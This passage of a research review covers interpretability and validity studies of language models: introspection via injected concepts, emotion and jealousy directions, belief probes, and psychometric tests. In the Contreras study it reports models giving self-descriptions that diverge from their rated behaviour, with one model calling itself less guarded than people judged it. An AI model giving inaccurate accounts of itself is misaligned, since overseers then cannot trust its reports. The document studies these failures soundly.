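- The influence is internal, so the model hasn't inferred the state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model represents the state as a state before reporting it. Stimulating neurons for "love" might make a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", but that could be a mere impulse to output the word.

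Lindsey injected known concepts into a model's activations so that the model's reports about its own state could be checked. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for that word. A new prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one, while Lindsey added the word's direction to the residual stream. A trial succeeded if the reply was coherent and affirmed an injection before naming the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer the injection from its own text.

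Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Choosing the best settings probably inflates this figure a little. In 100 trials without an injection, the models that Anthropic had released to users gave no false alarms. If the real false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, that result would occur only about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Most failures were simple denials, but after an injection of "ocean", one reply denied detecting a thought and still mentioned the ocean: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

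Lindsey tested whether the injection simply makes the model more likely to answer yes to anything by injecting the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. Affirmative answers did not increase. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, injections also favoured "Yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, by enough to explain the whole apparent effect. Each new model therefore needs its own control for this bias.

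### The components behind the reports

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B and looked for the mechanism. The model reported an injection on about 39 per cent of injected trials and on none of the others. It reported "trees" 97 per cent of the time but never reported "monuments". Macar and colleagues divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32 per cent into 242 that the model detected fairly often and 258 that it detected rarely or never.

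Perhaps the first group's vectors merely happen to point towards "yes". To test this, they took the difference between the two groups' average vectors and split every concept vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. They then exchanged one part or the other between the groups:

| Detection rate | Often detected | Rarely detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Part along the direction exchanged | 39.0% | 34.2% |
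| Remainder exchanged | 44.4% | 32.8% |

The two exchanges had similar effects, so the remainder matters about as much as the direction. If the direction alone determined the answer, the first exchange would have reversed the two rates and the second would have changed nothing.

Another test used pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected A − B on some trials and B − A on others. These vectors are opposites, so if one pushes the model towards "yes" along a single direction, the other must push it away. Yet both vectors triggered reports in 23.3 per cent of pairs from the often-detected group, compared with 3.2 per cent from the other group.

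Macar and colleagues found the components using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP computes. They identified the 200 features that most favoured "No" over "Yes" and called them gates. The typical gate is most active when nothing has been injected, and becomes less active as an injection gets stronger in either direction. Returning the gates to their normal values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying their values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model report injections that hadn't happened, up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The same interventions on the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no such effects.

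Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", each of which becomes more active as an injection along its preferred direction gets stronger. Together they suppress the gates. Resetting all of them roughly doubled the main gate's activity, but small groups of them had little effect on detection.

The design resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names switched off a default tendency not to answer. The exchanges and the opposite injections rule out a single direction towards "yes", but there could also be a subtler yes-bias, in which any strong disturbance weakens a general habit of answering no. This is plausible because many of the gates are active on text in or just before negative answers to questions. Lindsey's unrelated questions are the right control for this, and Opus 4.1 passed it, but Gemma may differ.

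### When the ability appears in training

The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released copies of the model from successive stages of training, so Macar and colleagues could see when the ability arose. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, it reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. After DPO, the model reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

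They then retrained the earlier copy themselves. Training on preference pairs gave a difference of 14.4 points, but training on the same pairs with shuffled preferences gave only 0.6, and training only to imitate the preferred replies gave −13.5. The ability therefore seems to depend on the contrast between better and worse replies. The subject mattered less, since training on any single subject area produced some of the ability.

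Much of what DPO adds may be the ability to say "no" reliably when there is no injection. Before any such training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one, so its claims carried no information about whether one had occurred. Its main gate also responded much less clearly to injections.

Later training can also hide the ability. At a lower injection strength, ablating Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Macar and colleagues suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. A low score on the injection test may therefore reflect this learned denial more than a lack of information.

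### What a pass leaves open

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could locate an injection, because answers to a yes-or-no question may reflect bias. The prompt listed ten words, and the model had to output the label of the altered word or "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered correctly on 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the positions. A general push towards "yes" can't explain this. However, the rates overstate performance on ordinary concepts, because the study used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

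They found 32 "gate heads" that influence whether the model reports a position and one or two "router heads" that influence which position it reports. When they combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' position on 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position on 3 to 5 per cent. Macar and colleagues found no individual attention head that mattered much, but their task was different. Reporting a location requires carrying information between positions, which is what attention heads do. The two kinds of gate share a name and a role, but nobody has shown that they are part of the same mechanism.

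Injecting random directions of the same size produced no more reports than injecting nothing. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was injected and not to just any disturbance. The comparison is uneven because they had screened the concepts for success but not the random directions.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think general sensitivity to anything unusual is still the likelier explanation. They added trials in which they used the prompt to tell the model to be obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 48.5 per cent of these trials, but on only 10.9 per cent of trials with a real injection. However, the prompt also required the model to mention the concept in every response, and the instructions called for it to name a concept only if it claimed an injection, so claiming one was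 a way to obey the prompt.

Another of their results avoids this problem. When Llama-3.1-70B could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, it labelled 40.2 per cent of real injections correctly in one version of the test and attributed 37.6 per cent to the prompt. It could name a concept with either answer. The model evidently had little information about where the disturbance came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source, so this result doesn't rule out introspection either.

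Their deeper objection concerns Lindsey's fourth criterion. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds some length could detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's thoughts. To distinguish such a rule from a representation of the model's thoughts, they suggest testing long vectors without an injection and injections that leave the length normal.

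Passing the best-controlled versions of the experiment shows that a model's report depends on an internal change it couldn't have read from its text, but not that the model reports its reasoning or motives accurately. Even within the injection task, detecting a concept and naming it seem to be partly separate. Returning Gemma's gates to normal removed three-quarters of its detections, but when the researchers started its reply with a claim of detection, its success at naming the concept fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

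Lindsey also found that when an experimenter writes an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's reply, the model usually labels it unintended afterwards, but tends to label it intended if the word's direction was injected beforehand. Injection affected this behaviour most at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts. Resetting the gates during this task would show whether the behaviour and the detection share a mechanism. Until someone does that, it is safer to use "introspection" for a group of tasks than for a single ability.

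### Emotional words and emotional situations

A supposed emotion direction might merely detect words like "devastated". Keeman (2026) tested this in *Whether, Not Which*, using six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and 96 short scenes containing no emotion words. One scene describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn across from it. Probes separated such scenes from neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Without emotion words, the AUROC for identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed fell by 1 to 7 per cent.

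Patching gave a similar division. Activations from text with emotion words helped models classify scenes without such words, whichever emotion the source text expressed. The activations seem to have carried the information that the text was emotional, but not which emotion it expressed. Removing emotion words doesn't remove every verbal cue, because "urn" suggests grief almost as strongly as "grief" does. Keeman reduced this problem by writing scenes on three different topics for each emotion.

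Steering a model along an emotion direction can also change what it writes, but the text isn't always coherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. How distinct the emotions look depends on the layer. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared 20 emotion directions in a 24-layer model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 at layer 6, 0.36 at layer 12 and 0.93 at layer 24. A researcher who looked only at the last layer might therefore treat all 20 as one category.

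### Taking jealousy apart

A psychological theory can provide a more demanding test, because it predicts how the parts of an emotion interact. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied the jealousy people feel when someone outdoes them. In the theory they use, another person's superiority triggers jealousy, and the contest's relevance to one's self-image amplifies it. For example, a reserve baseball player who dreams of pitching should envy the teammate who gets the job, while a reserve who joined only for course credits should hardly mind.

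For each ingredient they wrote 200 pairs of scenes that differed only in that respect, and computed a difference-in-means direction. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show and the next singer is either superb or just as bad. They did the same for jealousy itself and for a placebo, whether the events happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday. After removing the overlap between the ingredients' directions, they scored new scenes along each one and fitted the equation

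J = β₀ + β₁S + β₂R + β₃W

where J, S, R and W are the scores for jealousy, superiority, relevance and weekday. In all eight models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, superiority and relevance had substantial positive weights in the middle and late layers, the weekday's weight was near zero, and the equation fitted well.

This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the theory says relevance amplifies the effect of superiority, while the equation just adds their separate effects. Shou and Guan's five-point scale assigns 5 to scenes with both superiority and relevance, 2 to superiority alone, and 1 to relevance alone or neither. With equal numbers of each scene, the best additive equation explains 79 per cent of the variation in these scores, even though it wrongly predicts that relevance matters just as much when nobody is superior. A good fit therefore can't show that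 the model follows the theory. Adding a term for S × R would test the prediction directly.

The equation may also fit for a purely geometric reason, because all four scores come from the same activation. If the jealousy direction were 0.6 times the superiority direction plus 0.8 times the relevance direction, J would equal 0.6S + 0.8R for any text, even one unrelated to jealousy. The placebo does show that not every direction receives a weight, but something unpleasant but irrelevant, such as bad weather, would be a stricter test than a change of weekday.

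Steering comes closer to a real test. Shou and Guan added each ingredient's direction to scenes with low jealousy and subtracted it from scenes with high jealousy, and the models' ratings moved as expected, while the weekday direction did little. If steering works like switching an ingredient on, their scale predicts these ratings for the low-jealousy scenes:

| Scene | Before | Superiority added | Relevance added |
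|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ingredient | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance only | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Superiority only | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The theory predicts that, averaged over the three rows, adding superiority should raise the rating by 1.7 points and adding relevance by 1. Shou and Guan found instead that relevance had the slightly larger effect, which they took as a sign that it acts as an amplifier. This mismatch isn't decisive, because the low-jealousy scenes may not have been evenly divided among the three types. The subtraction results fit the theory better. Removing superiority should lower a rating of 5 to 1, while removing relevance should lower it only to 2, and superiority did have the slightly larger effect. Reporting the addition results separately for each row would test the theory more directly, because it predicts that adding relevance matters in only one of them.

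### Two strategies compared

Ruling out simpler explanations has no natural end. If a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the reports, a general response to disturbance might, and if that doesn't, a response to the length of the vector might. Each control still helps, because it rules out an explanation that would have made the category useless for prediction. The method also doesn't require an agreed theory of introspection, which philosophers don't have.

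A theory's predicted structure is easier to clearly refute, provided that the analysis allows it to fail. The theory also makes predictions about cases the researcher hasn't used. For example, according to the literature on jealousy, people envy those who resemble them, so a direction found using superiority and relevance should also respond to similarity. If it did, the category would be projectable, meaning that it supports predictions about new cases, which researchers can't show by excluding alternatives, however many they exclude.

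But human stories have this structure too, so a model that has learned only how jealous characters behave should combine superiority and relevance correctly. Shou and Guan's models rated jealousy in written scenes. The results concern how models judge jealousy, and they don't show that any model has a state that works as jealousy does in a person.

Testing for such a state would take both strategies. A researcher could have a model compete with another model, and vary who wins and whether the model's instructions treat the task as central to its role. The theory predicts when the jealousy direction should become active and when it should affect how the model treats its rival. As a control, the same model would read an account of the same contest between two other models. If the direction is just as active during the reading, and ablating it during the model's own contest doesn't change how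 the model treats its rival, the direction probably encodes what the model learned about jealousy from human writing.

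## Can behaviour alone settle whether a category is real?

Researchers who look for mental states in a model usually start with an everyday word, such as "belief", and search the activations for something that fits it. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that this method is too fragile to show what a model believes, wants or intends, and that researchers should first test how models behave in many different situations. Their argument also applies to deception, which is defined partly by what the model believes.

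### Believing and accepting

The method they criticise begins with a list of features that define a mental state. For belief, a representation might have to be accurate, fit with the model's other representations, occur across many topics and guide what the model does. Researchers then train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and check whether the direction the probe finds has these features.

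One such probe, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, so it was not detecting truth in general. A probe that worked on both could still be detecting a related property, such as being widely believed by experts, because most true statements in a training set also have that property.

Friedman and Duede's main worry is that probes can't distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent when planning the defence, but not when deciding whether to lend the client money. An acceptance can guide action, fit with other acceptances and occur across many subjects, so a representation of something merely accepted could pass most of the tests for belief. Beliefs, however, respond to evidence and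 stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake.

Suppose a user tells a model to assume that a bridge can carry 10 tonnes, and the model plans a delivery route over it. If the model then advises against sending a full school bus across, it probably accepted the claim for the task without believing it. A probe trained on true and false statements in a single setting could not detect this difference.

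However, a researcher could read the same probe while varying the stakes and the evidence. If the probe's score stayed constant while the model's choices changed with the stakes, that would be informative. The objection therefore applies more to testing in a single context than to probes. Friedman and Duede reply that designing a suitable dataset would be its own research project.

Findings about intentions can also be interpreted in more than one way. When Claude planned to end a line of verse with "hat", the alternative "cat" still influenced how it wrote the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took such effects as evidence that the model was not committed to its plan in the way a person would be. Friedman and Duede point out that people often keep a backup plan, which affects how they carry out their main one.

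### Severe tests

Their alternative relies on what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Suppose a true hypothesis passes each of two tests 95 per cent of the time, while a false one passes the first 80 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. Someone who started at even odds should be 54 per cent confident in a hypothesis that passes the first test (0.95/1.75), but 95 per cent confident if it passes the second instead (0.95/1.00).

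Friedman and Duede would make tests severe by varying the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available and the conversation so far. They cite an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about an issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Anyone deciding how far to trust a model late in a long conversation can use this result without settling whether the model has beliefs.

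Neuroscientists had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that prey produce signals that cover much less of the body. Experiments with these localised signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. This is a good argument for studying behaviour first, but not for studying it alone, because what the researchers discovered was a mechanism.

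Friedman and Duede accept that a result in one context may not hold in another, and regard this as proper caution. But it is a serious limitation for a category, which is useful because it lets people predict cases they haven't tested. Their four factors, with only five settings each, give 625 combinations.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to judge categories from behaviour. The simplest way to validate a test is to correlate it with an independent measure of what it should predict, as when a university compares entrance scores with later grades. For a trait such as anxiety, no single outcome can serve as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed judging such tests by a network of relations between the trait, other traits and observable behaviour. They called the network "nomological", from the Greek for "lawful"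 (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

A network for sycophancy might predict that models that agree with false sums also overpraise poems, and that both tendencies weaken when the user asks for criticism. If the predictions fail, either the tests or the idea of sycophancy as one trait is flawed.

Two kinds of evidence are especially important. Convergent evidence is a high correlation between tests of the same trait, and discriminant evidence is a lower correlation between tests of different traits. Two sycophancy tests provide both if, across models, they correlate at 0.7 with each other and each correlates at 0.2 with a test of wordiness. If each also correlates at 0.7 with the wordiness test, they provide little reason to think that sycophancy is a separate trait.

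*The Social Sycophancy Scale* applies this approach to people's ratings of chatbots. Its eight items formed three factors, uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, which correlated with one another at 0.27 to 0.62. This separation resembles the split between agreement and praise inside models. A general factor also accounted for about 70 per cent of the variance in total scores, though it could partly reflect raters' overall impression of a chatbot.

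*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares this account with a stricter one from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, on which a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular landmark, and not for reasoning in general. Borsboom objects that networks rarely pick out one trait unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that richer networks should be easier to build for models, since the same model can take any number of tests. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists quantify validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

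### A factor that may be model size

Latent-factor models are the usual way to look for traits in a table of scores. They assume that

x = Lf + e

where x holds one model's scores on all the tests, f holds its levels of a few unobserved traits, L states how strongly each trait affects each test, and e is error specific to each test. If two standardised tests depend on a single trait with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, they should correlate at 0.72.

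In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied this method to 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. One factor explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. A curve based only on the number of parameters explained 47 per cent of the variation in this factor, so Kearns interpreted it as a stand-in for size, although it looked like general ability. Kearns then built a model in which size influences the traits and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The largest three factors in this model explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

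Kearns says that including size showed the general factor was an illusion. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no size variable gave almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to have made the difference. The curved versions fitted better on the usual measures, which is some reason to prefer them. Even so, a researcher can find one dominant ability or several in the same scores, depending on how they assume ability affects scores.

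In a stricter test, the new model had to predict a task left out of the analysis. Its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and it did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounted for about 70 per cent of it. Kearns makes no causal claim and suggests that experiments on models' internals could test one.

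### When questionnaires lose their structure

Personality questionnaires often include items with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Answers to opposite items correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Response bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance in people's answers and 81 to 90 per cent in models' answers.

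These two sets of figures are probably one finding expressed in two ways. If a trait T raises agreement with one kind of item and lowers agreement with the other, while a general tendency A raises both, then

r = (var A − var T) / (var A + var T) = 2b − 1

where b is the share of the variance due to A. A correlation of 0.61 gives b = 0.81, and −0.82 gives b = 0.09, as reported.

Other studies also find that the human structure is missing. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites two analyses in which personality tests produced arbitrary factors unlike the human ones. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires, one component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes that a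 model's score should not be read as a human trait until researchers have tested whether the items measure the same thing in models and people. However, the absence of the human structure doesn't prove that models lack the trait. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that the format of the test may not suit them.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) removed one possible cause by writing 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers and refusing too often. Each model answered every item 30 times. Five factors emerged, and they recurred when Contreras split the data in half or left out any one developer's models, with one weak exception. Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to ordinary prompts for the same five traits.

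The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation, at 0.40, and that estimate was uncertain because there were only 25 models.

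Answering a questionnaire is also behaviour, so the five factors do predict some behaviour, namely answers to similar questionnaires. But they mostly don't predict the behaviour they describe. Reliability tests did not expose this failure, but testing in varied contexts, as Friedman and Duede demand, would.

### Which mechanism is at work

Even with varied contexts, good performance may leave several mechanisms possible. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this point about understanding, which they divide into three tiers:

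- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that became active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and can track changes. A small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept a record of the board, and editing that record changed which moves it made.
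- Principled understanding replaces many memorised facts with a procedure that generates them.

A small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, where 55 + 71 = 13, shows why behaviour may not reveal the tier. It first memorised its training examples, scoring 100 per cent on them but poorly on new sums. It later learned to add numbers as rotations around a circle, which works for every sum. Ablations during training showed that the circular method had formed before accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent, which happened as the memorised answers faded. Behavioural tests run after the method formed but before the jump would have missed it.

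Behavioural tests can also overestimate what a model can do. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, some general and some shallow. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms, but other mechanisms that respond to content can overwhelm it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions", so a test with only sensible premises would have overestimated their grasp of logic.

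Someone who favours behaviour can rightly reply that an absurd premise is itself a behavioural test, and a fairly severe one. But a test is severe only against explanations that somebody has thought of. A researcher who knows that content affects the answer through a separate mechanism knows which premises to try.

### Grouping by meaning and mechanism

Researchers can also use both kinds of evidence to form the groups in the first place. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, sampled 500 different answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described each answer by two vectors. One encoded its meaning, and the other estimated how much each internal feature active on the question had promoted the answer's words. Their method chooses groups to minimise

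H + β[γDₑ + (1 − γ)Dₐ]

H is larger when there are more groups of similar size. Dₑ measures how much meanings vary within groups, and Dₐ does the same for the internal estimates. Raising β gives finer groups, and raising γ gives more weight to meaning.

The joint method had lower combined variation than grouping by meaning alone or by internal estimates alone in 94 per cent of settings. This is weak evidence, since only the joint method was designed to minimise that quantity. Cho and colleagues ran a better test by steering the model. For each group, they took a typical answer, scaled its 5 or 10 most important features up or down, and measured whether the group's answers became more or less probable. The correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was about 0.2 to 0.35 for the joint groups and close to zero for groups based on meaning alone. When they used a random answer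 from the same joint group instead of a typical one, the correlation was 0.10 to 0.22.

Answers with similar meanings therefore need not respond to the same intervention. But the correlations are modest, and the joint groups had an advantage because the internal estimates already approximate the effects of steering.

The groups also depend on how finely the method divides the answers. When asked who sang a song, the model named many different artists, and the coarsest groups separated the answers by sentence style, such as naming a solo singer or listing a band's members. That division reflects something in the model, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know whether the model named the right artist.

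### Enough evidence for the purpose

Both sides deny that one successful test shows a general capacity. Friedman and Duede also accept that mechanisms are worth studying, and Beckmann and Queloz rely on experiments in which researchers alter a model and observe how its behaviour changes. They still disagree about how much behavioural and mechanistic evidence can each establish, and the answer depends on what the category is used for.

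Behaviour alone is enough to measure harm. A regulator counting how often a model gives dangerous medical advice needs realistic prompts and reliable scoring, and the count is the same whatever mechanism produced the advice.

Behaviour can also be enough to predict new cases that resemble the tested ones. Under less familiar conditions, knowing the mechanism can improve predictions, as in the sentence-completion task, but only if the mechanism explains much of what the model is doing.

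The evidence needed to choose a remedy depends on where the remedy acts. A developer can try rephrasing a question or retrieving a document and see whether either corrects the error. Editing the model's internals requires evidence about mechanisms, because a direction that reduces one kind of sycophancy may barely affect another. The developer then needs a behavioural test to confirm that the edit worked.

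A claim that two behaviours share a cause needs evidence from inside the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends behavioural methods for closed models, which outside researchers usually can't inspect. With these methods, researchers can show that a category is predictive, even across models, but not that the behaviours in it share a cause.
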